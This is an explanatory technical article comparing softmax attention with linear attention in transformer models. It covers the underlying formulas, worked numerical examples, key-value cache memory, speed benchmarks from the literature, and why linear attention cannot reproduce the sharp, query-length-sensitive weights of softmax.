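# Linear attention compared with softmax attention: what changes, what it saves and what it loses

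## Softmax attention and what its exponential does

Attention lets a neural network combine information from different places in its input. For each position in a text, the network scores how relevant every earlier position is, turns the scores into weights, and takes the weighted average of the information at those positions. Attention is the core of the transformer, the network design that most large language models use. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer.

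Standard attention computes its weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. The exponential lets a network put nearly all the weight on one item out of thousands. It also requires comparing every position with every other, which takes a lot of computation when the input is long. Linear attention replaces the exponential with an inner product of queries and keys transformed by a feature map, so it can summarize earlier positions in a state of fixed size.

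### Queries, keys, values and heads

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value, which are also vectors. The query represents the information useful at that token's position, the key represents what queries can match, and the value is the content the token passes on when a query matches its key well.

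To compare a query q with a key kᵢ, the layer takes their inner product (it multiplies them number by number and adds up the results) and divides by √d, where d is the length of the two vectors. The result is a score sᵢ. Softmax then turns the scores for n tokens into n weights:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)], with sᵢ = q·kᵢ / √d

The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. In a model that generates text, a causal mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so no position can use tokens that come after it.

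Suppose the tokens are "Mary and John left", the current token is "left" and d = 4. If the query and the key of "Mary" are both (2, 0, 1, 1), their inner product is 4 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 6, and dividing by √4 gives a score of 3. If the scores for "and", "John" and "left" are −1, 1 and 0, the exponentials of the four scores, in sentence order, are 20.09, 0.37, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 24.17. Dividing by this sum gives weights of 0.83, 0.02, 0.11 and 0.04, so the output at "left" is mostly the value of "Mary".

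A head has one set of query, key and value matrices. A layer runs many heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and joins their outputs. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads of dimension 64 in each attention layer. Meta's Llama-3-70B has 64 heads of dimension 128 in each of its 80 layers, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026). The attention weights that one head computes for a whole text form its attention matrix, which has one row for each query and one column for each key, and each row adds up to one.

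### What the exponential does and what the division does

The division makes each row add up to one, so the output is a weighted average and its size does not grow with the number of tokens. The exponential makes every score positive. Without it, dividing the four scores in the example by their sum, 3, would give "Mary" a weight of 1, "John" a third and "and" minus a third, and a negative weight makes no sense in an average.

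Many functions would cure that, however. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, write attention in a general form, as a similarity between query and key divided by the sum of all similarities, and the only condition they impose is that the similarity is never negative. Softmax attention is the case in which the similarity is exp(q·k/√d). What sets the exponential apart from the alternatives is how it treats differences. In the ratio of two weights the common sum cancels, which leaves

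wᵢ / wⱼ = exp(sᵢ − sⱼ)

The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves them unchanged. A score that is higher than another by 1 gets 2.7 times the weight, one higher by 5 gets 148 times, and one higher by 10 gets about 22,000 times. Doubling the length of the query doubles every score and therefore every difference, which squares the ratio between any two weights. In the example, this raises the weight of "Mary" from 7.4 to 54.6 times that of "John", and its share of the total from 0.83 to 0.98.

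Temperature is a number τ that divides all scores before the exponential, so the ratio of two weights becomes exp((sᵢ − sⱼ)/τ). Doubling the query has the same effect as setting τ to one half. As τ approaches zero, the largest score gets all the weight, a limit called hard attention. As τ grows, the weights approach equality. The √d in the formula is a fixed temperature. Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that if the entries of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their inner product has variance d, so vectors with more entries tend to produce larger scores. They suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where its gradients, which the network learns from, almost vanish.

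A trained head controls its sharpness mostly through the size of its queries and keys. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores has an upper bound proportional to the largest factors by which its query and key matrices can stretch a vector, so a head needs large parameters to be sharp.

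### Measuring sharpness

Sharpness is the degree to which the weights concentrate on a few items. The simplest measure is the largest weight. In *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019), for instance, the softmax model had three heads that attended to the previous token, and the median weight they put there was 93.5 percent. The other common measure is entropy,

H = −(w₁ ln w₁ + w₂ ln w₂ + … + wₙ ln wₙ)

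which is 0 when one token has all the weight and ln n when all n tokens share it equally. Because the logarithm is the natural one, the unit is the nat: one nat is the information in an event of probability 1/e, or about 37 percent. To compare inputs of different lengths, *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) divides the entropy by its maximum, which puts it between 0 and 1. The table applies these measures to the example, with a completely flat pattern for comparison.

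| Pattern | Mary | and | John | left | Largest weight | Entropy (nats) | Entropy / ln 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 1.11 | 0.80 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.98 | <0.01 | 0.02 | <0.01 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

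Neither measure distinguishes useful concentration from useless concentration. Because the weights must add up to one, a head's weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and in trained models it goes to a few "sink" tokens, above all the first token of the text. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and found 60 percent of the total weight on sinks. At the layers he tested, spreading a head's sink weight evenly over the last 64 tokens did more damage than removing the head. That fits the idea that the sink works as an off switch. Sinks also distort entropy figures. *Contribution Weights* (2026) gives an average entropy for LLaMA-8B of 1.21 nats with the first token and 2.61 without it, equivalent to even spreads over about 3 and 14 tokens.

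Nats also measure how well a language model predicts. The model's loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Its perplexity is e raised to the average loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect guessing among. For *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained a softmax model of about 340 million parameters. Its average loss was 2.39 nats on ordinary tokens, a perplexity of about 11, but only 0.89 nats on tokens that complete a rare pair already seen in the same text.

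Such tokens made up 1.7 percent of the sample, so doing a full nat worse on every one of them would raise a model's average loss by only 0.017 nats. Models with similar perplexity can therefore differ greatly in their ability to look things up. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) reports a possible example. Among its models with 0.6 billion parameters, those with heads of dimension 256 ended with the lowest training loss, but those with heads of dimension 512 scored best on a set of long-context tasks, at 41.2 out of 100 compared with 35.5 for dimension 256. The spread between training runs was about as large as that gap, so the example is suggestive at most.

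### What sharp weights are for

Copying a name is the clearest case. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". On sentences of this kind, the model preferred the correct name, here "Mary", to the repeated one 99.3 percent of the time. They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice and suppress attention to it. Others, the "name movers", then put an average of 0.59 of their attention weight on "Mary" and copy the name.

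To check the copying, Wang and colleagues simulated what a name mover would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the five most favoured tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The mechanism would fail if the weights were equal, because each of the sentence's 14 tokens (counting the comma) would receive about 7 percent, and "John", which appears twice, would contribute twice as much as "Mary".

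Induction heads, as described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), similarly search the text for an earlier instance of the current token, attend to the token that followed it, and raise that token's probability. For example, if "Smith" followed "Mary" earlier in the text, the head makes "Smith" more likely after the next "Mary".

In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made attention less sharp by raising the softmax temperature in every head of a trained model, aiming to make it forget particular facts. They tested it on questions about invented authors and separated the words of each answer into factual words and function words such as "is" and "the". As the temperature rose, the loss grew far more steeply on the factual words. Changing any setting a model was trained with will do some harm, so the difference between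 the two kinds of word is more informative than the rise itself. This difference suggests that a model can handle grammar with blurred attention but needs precise matches to recall facts.

Even in a softmax model, most attention is not used for copying. In Oskin's census, which used 2,048-token passages from novels, half of the weight outside the sinks went to the current token and the 64 before it, while copying from an earlier occurrence of the current word and the induction pattern together took about 6 percent. But only a small group of heads in the middle and late layers, which read from earlier occurrences of the current word, improved the prediction of the next token beyond what a simple count of those occurrences gives. Losing sharp attention would therefore affect only a small part of what heads do, but that part is hard to replace.

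Concentrating softmax attention on one token gets harder as the number of tokens n grows. At temperature 1, if the other n − 1 tokens have equal scores, a token needs a score ln(n − 1) higher than theirs to receive half of the weight. This gap is 8.3 for 4,000 tokens and 13.8 for a million. Without the exponential, the token's similarity would have to be 3,999 or 999,999 times that of each other token. The required gap grows slowly, but the scores may not keep up with it. Veličković and colleagues showed that no weight can exceed exp(δ/τ)/n, where δ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores and τ is the temperature, so if δ is bounded, every weight shrinks towards zero as tokens are added.

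They also measured the gap in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The gap averaged 5.69 across heads, which at temperature 1 caps the largest weight at about 7 percent. The widest gap was 14.78, which raises the cap to nearly 100 percent. So only a few heads can put most of their weight on one token among 4,000.

One remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the input length n, as many long-context models do. Proposed growth rates range from √(log n) to (log n)². *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) derives the right rate from the number of scores close to the top one. A factor below this scale leaves the leading tokens unseparated, while one above it makes the entropy of the attention weights collapse.

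### The cost of comparing every pair

Each query must be compared with every key, because a token's weight depends on the exponential of its score with that particular query. For n tokens, the attention matrix has n² entries, or about half as many under a causal mask. With the mask, a text of 4,096 tokens requires about 8 million comparisons per head, and a text 32 times as long requires about 8.6 billion. Vaswani and colleagues give the work per layer as on the order of n²·d, where d is the width of the whole model, against n·d² for a recurrent network, which reads the tokens one after another. Attention therefore took less computation when texts were shorter than the model was wide, as was usual for sentence translation in 2017. Texts can now be much longer than the model is wide. Llama-3-70B, for example, has a width of 8,192, and its users may give it 128,000 tokens.

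Memory in training can also grow quadratically with sequence length, because a direct implementation stores the full attention matrix to compute the gradients, as Katharopoulos and colleagues point out. Newer implementations process the matrix in blocks and never store it whole, which solves the memory problem, but the amount of arithmetic is still quadratic.

During generation, a model produces one token at a time, and each new query needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. The model stores these in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. Even with the cache, the work for each new token is proportional to the length of the text so far.

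The size of the cache is 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number, where the 2 stands for keys and values. In Llama-3-70B, each group of eight query heads shares one set of keys and values, which leaves 8 key-value heads per layer. At two bytes per number, each token takes up 327,680 bytes. Singh calculates 42 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens and 328 gigabytes for a million, which is more than four Nvidia H100 accelerators can hold at 80 gigabytes each.

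The model must read the whole cache for every token it produces, and this time is spent moving data rather than doing arithmetic. Serving many users at once does not reduce the reading per user, since they can share the model's parameters but each conversation has its own cache. Sharing keys and values between more heads, or storing them in compressed form, reduces the bytes per token, but the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

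## How linear attention works and what it saves

Linear attention needs no key-value cache, because its similarity function splits into a part that depends on the query and a part that depends on the key. The model keeps a running sum of the key parts and reuses it for every later query. This sum takes the same amount of memory after a million tokens as after ten. Katharopoulos and colleagues derived this form of attention in 2020.

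### The derivation

In the general form of attention, the output for a query q is

y = [sim(q, k₁)·v₁ + … + sim(q, kₙ)·vₙ] / [sim(q, k₁) + … + sim(q, kₙ)]

where sim is the similarity. Linear attention uses

sim(q, k) = φ(q)·φ(k)

where the feature map φ turns a query or a key into a vector of C numbers, its features. Every term above and below the fraction line now contains φ(q), so φ(q) moves outside both sums:

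y = φ(q)ᵀS / φ(q)ᵀZ

S = φ(k₁)v₁ᵀ + … + φ(kₙ)vₙᵀ

Z = φ(k₁) + … + φ(kₙ)

The superscript T marks a vector written as a row. Multiplying the column φ(k) by the row vᵀ gives a table with one row for each feature and one column for each entry of the value. The state S is the sum of these tables, and the vector Z is the sum of the feature vectors φ(k), so neither contains the query. The inner product of Z with φ(q) is the normaliser, the sum of all the similarities.

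For all queries at once, the same step changes the order of two matrix multiplications, from (φ(Q)φ(K)ᵀ)V to φ(Q)(φ(K)ᵀV), without changing the result. The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values. The first (pairwise) order creates an n × n intermediate matrix, while the second (state) order creates one with C rows and as many columns as a value has entries.

A causal mask complicates this, because position i may use only tokens 1 to i and so needs its own S and Z. Computing each of them from scratch would bring the quadratic cost back. But each is the previous one plus a single new term:

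Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ)vᵢᵀ

Zᵢ = Zᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ)

yᵢ = φ(qᵢ)ᵀSᵢ / φ(qᵢ)ᵀZᵢ

with S₀ and Z₀ equal to zero. These equations describe a recurrent network: it reads a token, updates a fixed-size memory and produces an output. During training the whole text is available, so the model can still process all positions in parallel. During generation it runs one step at a time and keeps only the latest S and Z.

Training also needs gradients at every position, and a plain implementation stores every intermediate Sᵢ to compute them. This multiplies the memory by 64 in a head of dimension 64. Katharopoulos and colleagues derived the gradients by hand and found that they are running sums too, forwards through the text for the queries and backwards for the keys and values. Their implementation stores no intermediate states and took about 200 lines of GPU code.

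### A three-token example

Suppose a head uses vectors with two entries and has read three tokens. The feature map φ(x) = elu(x) + 1 adds 1 to any entry that is zero or more. The current query is (2, 0), so φ(q) = (3, 1).

| Token | k | φ(k) | v | φ(q)·φ(k) | Linear weight | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (3, 1) | (4, 0) | 10 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 10) | 6 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
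| 3 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (5, 5) | 4 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

In the pairwise order, the head computes the three similarities, divides each by their sum, 20, and averages the values: 0.5·(4, 0) + 0.3·(0, 10) + 0.2·(5, 5) = (3, 4). In the state order it never computes a weight. It updates S and Z as it reads:

| After token | First row of S | Second row of S | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (12, 0) | (4, 0) | (3, 1) |
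| 2 | (12, 10) | (4, 30) | (4, 4) |
| 3 | (17, 15) | (9, 35) | (5, 5) |

Then φ(q)ᵀS is 3·(17, 15) + 1·(9, 35) = (60, 80), the normaliser is 3·5 + 1·5 = 20, and the output is again (3, 4).

For this one query, the state order takes 18 multiplications, 12 of them to build S, while the pairwise order takes 12. But the state order can reuse S and Z for any other query over the same tokens, so each further query takes 6 multiplications instead of the 12 needed in the pairwise order. Both orders take 24 multiplications for two queries, and the state order takes fewer from the third query on.

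Each row of S is a weighted sum of the values, with weights supplied by one feature. The first row weights the three values by 3, 1 and 1. In *Efficient Attention*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2018) interpret these rows intuitively for images. One row might collect information about the people in a picture and another about the background, and each pixel's query then mixes the rows. Katharopoulos and colleagues describe *Efficient Attention* as concurrent with their own work.

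Shen and colleagues use the same reordering but normalise differently. They apply one softmax to the entries of each query and another to each feature of the keys across all positions, so every row of the implied attention matrix adds up to one without a division at the end. This property doesn't establish their conclusion that the result closely approximates softmax attention, because completely flat weights also add up to one. Their better evidence is that the change did not reduce accuracy in their object-detection experiments. Because the softmax over the keys includes later positions, their method as written suits images but not text generation.

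### Choosing the feature map

Negative similarities put negative weights into the average, and they can also bring the normaliser close to zero. Similarities of 2, −1 and −0.9 add up to 0.1, and dividing by 0.1 gives weights of 20, −10 and −9. These add up to one, but the output may be many times larger than any of the values, and a tiny change in the query can flip its sign. *cosFormer* (2022) names non-negativity and the concentration of the weights as two properties that may explain why softmax works well.

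The simplest safeguard is a feature map that never produces a negative number, since the inner product of two such vectors cannot be negative. This is sufficient but not necessary. Consider the map that lists all d² products of two entries of x. Some of its features may be negative, yet φ(q)·φ(k) equals (q·k)², which never is. Katharopoulos and colleagues considered this kind of map, but at d = 64 it has 4,096 features, and it takes less arithmetic than softmax attention only when the input is longer than 4,096 tokens. Their own experiments used shorter sequences, so they chose

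φ(x) = elu(x) + 1, which equals x + 1 for x ≥ 0 and eˣ for x < 0

and applied it to each entry separately. An entry of −2 becomes 0.14, an entry of 0 becomes 1 and an entry of 2 becomes 3. The number of features C is then simply d.

The obvious alternative is ReLU, which keeps positive entries and replaces negative ones with zero. Katharopoulos and colleagues preferred elu because the gradient of ReLU is zero wherever x is negative, so it gives no signal about how to change those entries during training. *PhysEDA* (2026), which uses linear attention in chip design, gives a second reason. If every entry of a query is negative, ReLU turns the query into zeros, the normaliser is zero, and the output is zero divided by zero. Using elu(x) + 1 avoids this because every feature is positive. *PhysEDA* still adds a millionth to each feature, in case they all shrink towards zero early in training.

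The choice between elu(x) + 1 and ReLU seems to matter little in practice. When *ViT-AdaLA* (2026) compared feature maps for adapting image models to linear attention, elu(x) + 1 gave a lower training loss than ReLU and two other options. *LiSA* (2026) found ReLU slightly ahead in a small image classifier, with 76.3 percent accuracy against 76.0 for elu, but a gap that small could easily be chance.

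### Why no feature map reproduces the exponential

If some φ satisfied φ(q)·φ(k) = exp(q·k/√d), a model could have softmax attention at linear cost. Such a map exists, but it has infinitely many features. *GatedFWA* (2025) constructs it from the Taylor series of the exponential:

exp(q·k/√d) = 1 + (q·k)/√d + (q·k)²/(2d) + (q·k)³/(6d√d) + …

Each power of q·k is an inner product of features of q and k. The features are the d entries for the first power, the d² products of two entries for the square, and the d³ products of three entries for the cube. At d = 64, that is 64, 4,096 and 262,144 features, and the power series for exp(q·k) has infinitely many terms.

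No φ with a finite number of features can reproduce the exponential similarity exactly. If φ has C features, then among any C + 1 keys, at least one has a feature vector that is a fixed weighted sum of the others. Its similarity to any query is then the same weighted sum of the other keys' similarities to that query. The exponentials of different keys have no such relation. *Quasi Linear Kernel Attention with Infinite Capacity* (2026) describes this in terms of rank, the number of independent rows in a matrix. C features limit the rank of the attention matrix to C, while the softmax similarity has no such limit.

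*A Practical Survey on Faster and Lighter Transformers* (2021) describes elu(x) + 1 as an approximation of softmax attention, but it is a loose one at best. In the three-token example, softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.89 and linear attention gives it 0.50. Because elu(x) + 1 does not imitate the exponential, it makes more sense to treat linear attention as a different operator, for which a model learns its own queries and keys.

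### The arithmetic of the saving

For n tokens in one head, softmax attention needs on the order of n²·d multiplications and additions, while linear attention needs on the order of n·C·M, where M is the length of a value. If the feature map is elu(x) + 1 and queries, keys and values all have length d, then C and M both equal d, and linear attention reduces the arithmetic by a factor of n/d. The table gives the figures for vectors of length 64.

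| Tokens | Softmax arithmetic | Linear arithmetic | Numbers in the key-value cache | Numbers in S and Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 262,144 | 262,144 | 8,192 | 4,160 |
| 1,000 | 64 million | 4.1 million | 128,000 | 4,160 |
| 10,000 | 6.4 billion | 41 million | 1.28 million | 4,160 |
| 100,000 | 640 billion | 410 million | 12.8 million | 4,160 |

The cache holds 128 numbers for each token, 64 for the key and 64 for the value. S holds 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers and Z holds 64. In general, S and Z together hold C·(M + 1) numbers whatever the length of the text, as *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) notes. The cache is larger than S and Z combined once the text reaches 33 tokens, and at 100,000 tokens it is about 3,000 times larger.

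In place of Llama-3-70B's 42-gigabyte cache for 128,000 tokens, linear attention with the same key-value heads and number format would need about 21 megabytes.

The saving is also large for images, because the number of positions grows with the square of the side length. Shen and colleagues calculate that a standard attention module on a grid of 256 by 256 positions needs 17.2 gigabytes of memory and 413 billion multiply-add operations. Their module needs 1/257 of the memory and 1/513 of the computation.

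Linear attention also speeds up generation, because it does the same amount of work for every new token, however long the text. In *Linear Transformers Are Faster After All*, Buckman and Gelada (2024) timed both kinds of model generating text. The time per token grew steadily for softmax attention and stayed flat for linear attention.

### When the saving is small

Based on operation counts alone, linear attention should be faster than softmax attention once the text has more tokens than a vector has entries. On real hardware, the text has to be much longer before linear attention is faster, at least for training. GPUs run large matrix multiplications at close to full speed, and softmax attention consists mostly of those. Computing linear attention with a state takes less arithmetic, but a straightforward version either loops over the tokens one by one or moves a separate matrix through memory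 for each token.

Buckman and Gelada timed copies of GPT-2 with linear attention, which can run in either order. A loop over the tokens was about ten times slower than a version that computes all the products φ(k)vᵀ at once and adds them up in parallel. The parallel version became faster than an ordinary pairwise implementation only at about 13,000 tokens. It became faster than a flash kernel, one of the newer programs that never store the whole attention matrix, only at about 100,000 tokens.

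Their remedy combines the two orders. The program cuts the text into chunks and computes S only at the chunk boundaries. For each query, it uses S to cover everything before the chunk and compares the query pairwise with the tokens inside the chunk. With the best chunk size, this was at least as fast as every alternative they tried, at every length. *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training* (2023) reports an implementation of linear attention that is faster than FlashAttention-2, a leading softmax kernel of the time, on texts as short as about 1,000 tokens.

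Softmax kernels have improved since. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, on which computing exponentials has become a bottleneck. Each processing block of the chip can do 8,192 matrix-multiplication operations per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials. For 128 queries, 128 keys and a head dimension of 128, the exponentials take 1,024 cycles, exactly as long as the matrix multiplications. The kernel therefore computes many of the exponentials with polynomials on other parts of the chip, and reaches 71 percent of the hardware's peak speed. A faster softmax kernel increases the text length at which linear attention becomes faster.

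*Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) compares the training speed of softmax models with that of Gated DeltaNet, a descendant of linear attention that corrects its state and can forget. At 32,000 tokens, one training step took 3.37 seconds with softmax attention and 0.96 seconds with Gated DeltaNet in every layer. The reported growth rates imply a much smaller difference at 4,000 tokens, roughly 1.15 seconds against 0.9. In the paper's main runs, with texts of 4,096 tokens, another descendant called Kimi Delta Attention trained more slowly than softmax attention, even though its computation grows only linearly with text length. At 4,096 tokens, the extra operations in its more elaborate update evidently take more time than the linear growth saves.

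### The experiments of 2020

Katharopoulos and colleagues trained linear attention to copy sequences of at most 128 symbols, using ten different symbols, and it reached the same loss as softmax attention. With so few tokens to tell apart, the task is a mild test of how sharply attention can focus. On a graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory, softmax attention ran out of memory beyond 4,096 tokens, while linear attention ran at every length the researchers tried, up to 65,536.

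The best-known results in "Transformers are RNNs" come from generating images one pixel value at a time. Quality is measured in bits per dimension, the average number of bits the model needs to encode one pixel value, so lower is better. On MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, linear attention scored 0.644 and softmax attention 0.621, a difference of about 18 bits per image. The linear model generated images about 317 times faster.

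On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the sequences are almost four times as long. Each model trained for a week on one GPU. Linear attention scored 3.40, slightly better than softmax attention's 3.47 (lower is better), and generated images about 4,460 times faster. The comparison is fair for equal computing time, but it is weak evidence about the quality of linear attention itself, because the linear model made three times as many passes through the data in that week.

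The speed-ups need a larger correction because the softmax model in these comparisons recomputed all its keys and values for every pixel, which no modern system does. In a supplement, Katharopoulos and colleagues added a softmax model with a key-value cache, and most of the advantage disappeared.

| Speed-up of linear attention | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Over softmax without a cache, many images at once | 317 | 4,460 |
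| Over softmax with a cache, many images at once | 19 | 56 |
| Over softmax with a cache, one image at a time, GPU | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Over softmax with a cache, one image at a time, CPU | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The gap between the second and third rows comes mostly from memory. The linear model's state is so small that one GPU could generate 10,000 MNIST images at once, whereas the softmax model's growing cache limited how many images fit. When generating a single image, which leaves most of the GPU idle, the linear model ran faster on a CPU than on the GPU, because attention took so little compute that stepping through the pixels took most of the time.

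Speech recognition gave the least favourable result for linear attention. The models identified phonemes, the distinct sounds of speech, in 80 hours of recordings of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*. Softmax attention made errors on 5.12 percent of phonemes, linear attention on 8.08 percent and a recurrent network on 10.94 percent. Linear attention was about three times faster per pass through the data. All the models trained until they stopped improving, so more training time would probably not have closed the gap between linear and softmax attention. The recordings were short, at 800 frames on average and 2,400 at most, so linear attention lost accuracy at lengths where softmax attention was still practical.

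## What the simpler weights cannot express

The weights of linear attention can stay nearly flat even when one key matches the query perfectly, as happens in a single untrained head with hand-placed keys. This is one likely cause of the extra errors that linear attention made in speech recognition.

### Eight keys on a circle

Suppose eight keys are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 in two dimensions, at angles of 0, 45, 90 degrees and so on. The query is (10, 0), which points in the same direction as the first key. An ideal lookup would return only the first key's value. Softmax here runs at temperature 1, without dividing by √d, and linear attention uses φ(x) = elu(x) + 1, so φ(q) = (11, 1).

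| Angle | q·k | Softmax weight | φ(k) | φ(q)·φ(k) | Linear weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10 | 0.903 | (2, 1) | 23.00 | 0.219 |
| 45° | 7.07 | 0.048 | (1.71, 1.71) | 20.49 | 0.195 |
| 90° | 0 | <0.001 | (1, 2) | 13.00 | 0.124 |
| 135° | −7.07 | <0.001 | (0.49, 1.71) | 7.13 | 0.068 |
| 180° | −10 | <0.001 | (0.37, 1) | 5.05 | 0.048 |
| 225° | −7.07 | <0.001 | (0.49, 0.49) | 5.92 | 0.056 |
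| 270° | 0 | <0.001 | (1, 0.37) | 11.37 | 0.108 |
| 315° | 7.07 | 0.048 | (1.71, 0.49) | 19.27 | 0.183 |

The exponentials of the eight scores add up to 24,383, and the first key contributes 22,026 of that, so its softmax weight is 0.90. The eight linear similarities add up to 105.2, and the first key contributes 23, so its linear weight is 0.22. The entropy of the softmax weights is 0.39 nats, while that of the linear weights is 1.95, close to the maximum of ln 8 = 2.08. Even the key that points away from the query gets 5 percent of the linear weight.

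Increasing the magnitude of the query vector sharpens the softmax weights but has almost no effect on the linear attention weights. The next table shows the weight on the first key as the magnitude increases, with ReLU features included for comparison.

| Query length | Softmax | Linear, elu(x) + 1 | Linear, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
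| 20 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

The keys alone determine the ceiling of 0.23. The first feature sums to 8.77 over the eight keys, and the first key contributes 2 of that, a share of 0.23. The second feature also sums to 8.77, and the first key contributes 1, a share of 0.11. Each feature defines a fixed pattern of shares over the keys. The weights for any query are a weighted average of the two patterns, and the query only sets how much each pattern counts. An average cannot exceed the larger of the two shares, so no query, whatever its length or direction, can give the first key more than 0.23. As L grows, the weights for the query (L, 0) approach the first pattern.

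### Query length cancels

Because a longer query acts like a lower softmax temperature, a head can set its own temperature for each token. Meng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Norm×Direction*, found this pattern in a trained Swin Transformer, an image model, where longer queries went with lower attention entropy and key length had no consistent effect.

Linear attention loses this control because of the normaliser. If φ(q) grows by some factor, that factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. With ReLU features the cancellation is exact, because tripling a query triples its ReLU. With elu(x) + 1 it holds only in the limit, as the entries grow and the added 1 matters less.

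The weights then depend only on the direction of φ(q), so different queries can get identical weights. On the circle, elu(x) + 1 turns the queries (0, 0), (5, 5) and (−5, −5) into multiples of (1, 1), so all three produce the same eight weights. The query (−5, −5) points at the key at 225 degrees, yet that key gets the lowest weight, 0.056, while the opposite key, at 45 degrees, gets the highest, 0.195.

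Han, Pu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Bridging the Divide* that this difference is general. They call an attention function injective if different queries always give different weights. Softmax attention is injective as long as the keys do not all lie on one hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a line. If two queries p and q give the same softmax weights, their scores must differ by the same constant c for every key, because the weights determine the differences between a query's scores. Then (q − p)·k = c for every key k, so all the keys lie on one hyperplane unless p and q are equal.

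Normalised linear attention is never injective if φ is continuous and has as many features as the query has entries, so some different queries get the same weights. The weights depend on φ(q) only through its direction, which takes d − 1 numbers to specify if φ(q) has d entries. A continuous map cannot give every point of a d-dimensional space its own point in a (d − 1)-dimensional one, so some pair of queries must share a direction. The proof does not cover maps with more features than query entries. Injectivity is also a weak property, since two sets of weights can differ and still both be almost uniform.

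Han and colleagues then looked for such collisions in DeiT-T, a small image classifier, by counting pairs of queries whose weights differed by less than 0.001 in total distance. Almost no image had such a pair under softmax attention, while many had more than 32 under linear attention. The fixed threshold probably exaggerates the contrast, because flat sets of weights are closer together to begin with.

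A more direct test removes the length of the query from softmax attention and leaves the exponential in place. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Magnitude Neglect in Linear Attention*, divided every query in DeiT-T by its own length. Accuracy fell from 72.2 to 70.0 percent, compared with 69.8 for linear attention. Han and colleagues applied ReLU to the query before doing the same, which discards more information, yet got 70.6, so differences of half a point here are probably noise. The results are consistent with query length accounting for most of the gap in this model. But the test does not isolate query length, because a query of length 1 also prevents any score from exceeding the length of the key. This removes sharpness in general, along with the head's control over it.

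Two changes restore the effect of the query's length while keeping computation linear in the number of tokens. Han and colleagues subtract the average similarity instead of dividing by the sum, then add 1/n so that the weights still add up to one. A longer query now produces larger differences between weights, and the function from queries to weights is injective under mild conditions. However, the weights can be negative. On the circle, with elu(x) + 1 and a query of length 10, they would range from −8.0 to 10.0, so the output would no longer be a weighted average.

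Meng and colleagues keep the division but raise the entries of the query's direction to the power λ(τ + tanh‖q‖), where ‖q‖ is the query's length and λ and τ are constants. The power grows with the length until tanh levels off at 1. Since the exponent depends only on the query, the model can still build the state from the keys in advance, but the exponent cannot change the patterns that the keys define. A query along an axis of the circle has the direction (1, 0), which stays the same under any power.

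### Rank: one pattern per feature

The rank of a linear attention matrix is at most C, the number of features, because each query's row is a weighted sum of the same C patterns. *Quasi Linear Kernel Attention with Infinite Capacity* explains that the normaliser does not raise this limit, because dividing by it scales each row by a single number, which leaves the rank unchanged.

The limit matters when different queries need different items. If each of N queries should pick its own key out of N, the ideal attention matrix is the identity matrix, which has rank N. The same paper proves that the sum of squared differences from this ideal is at least N − C for any linear attention with C features. Equal weights, which select nothing, give N − 1. With 64 features and 1,000 keys, the sum is therefore at least 936, compared with 999 for equal weights.

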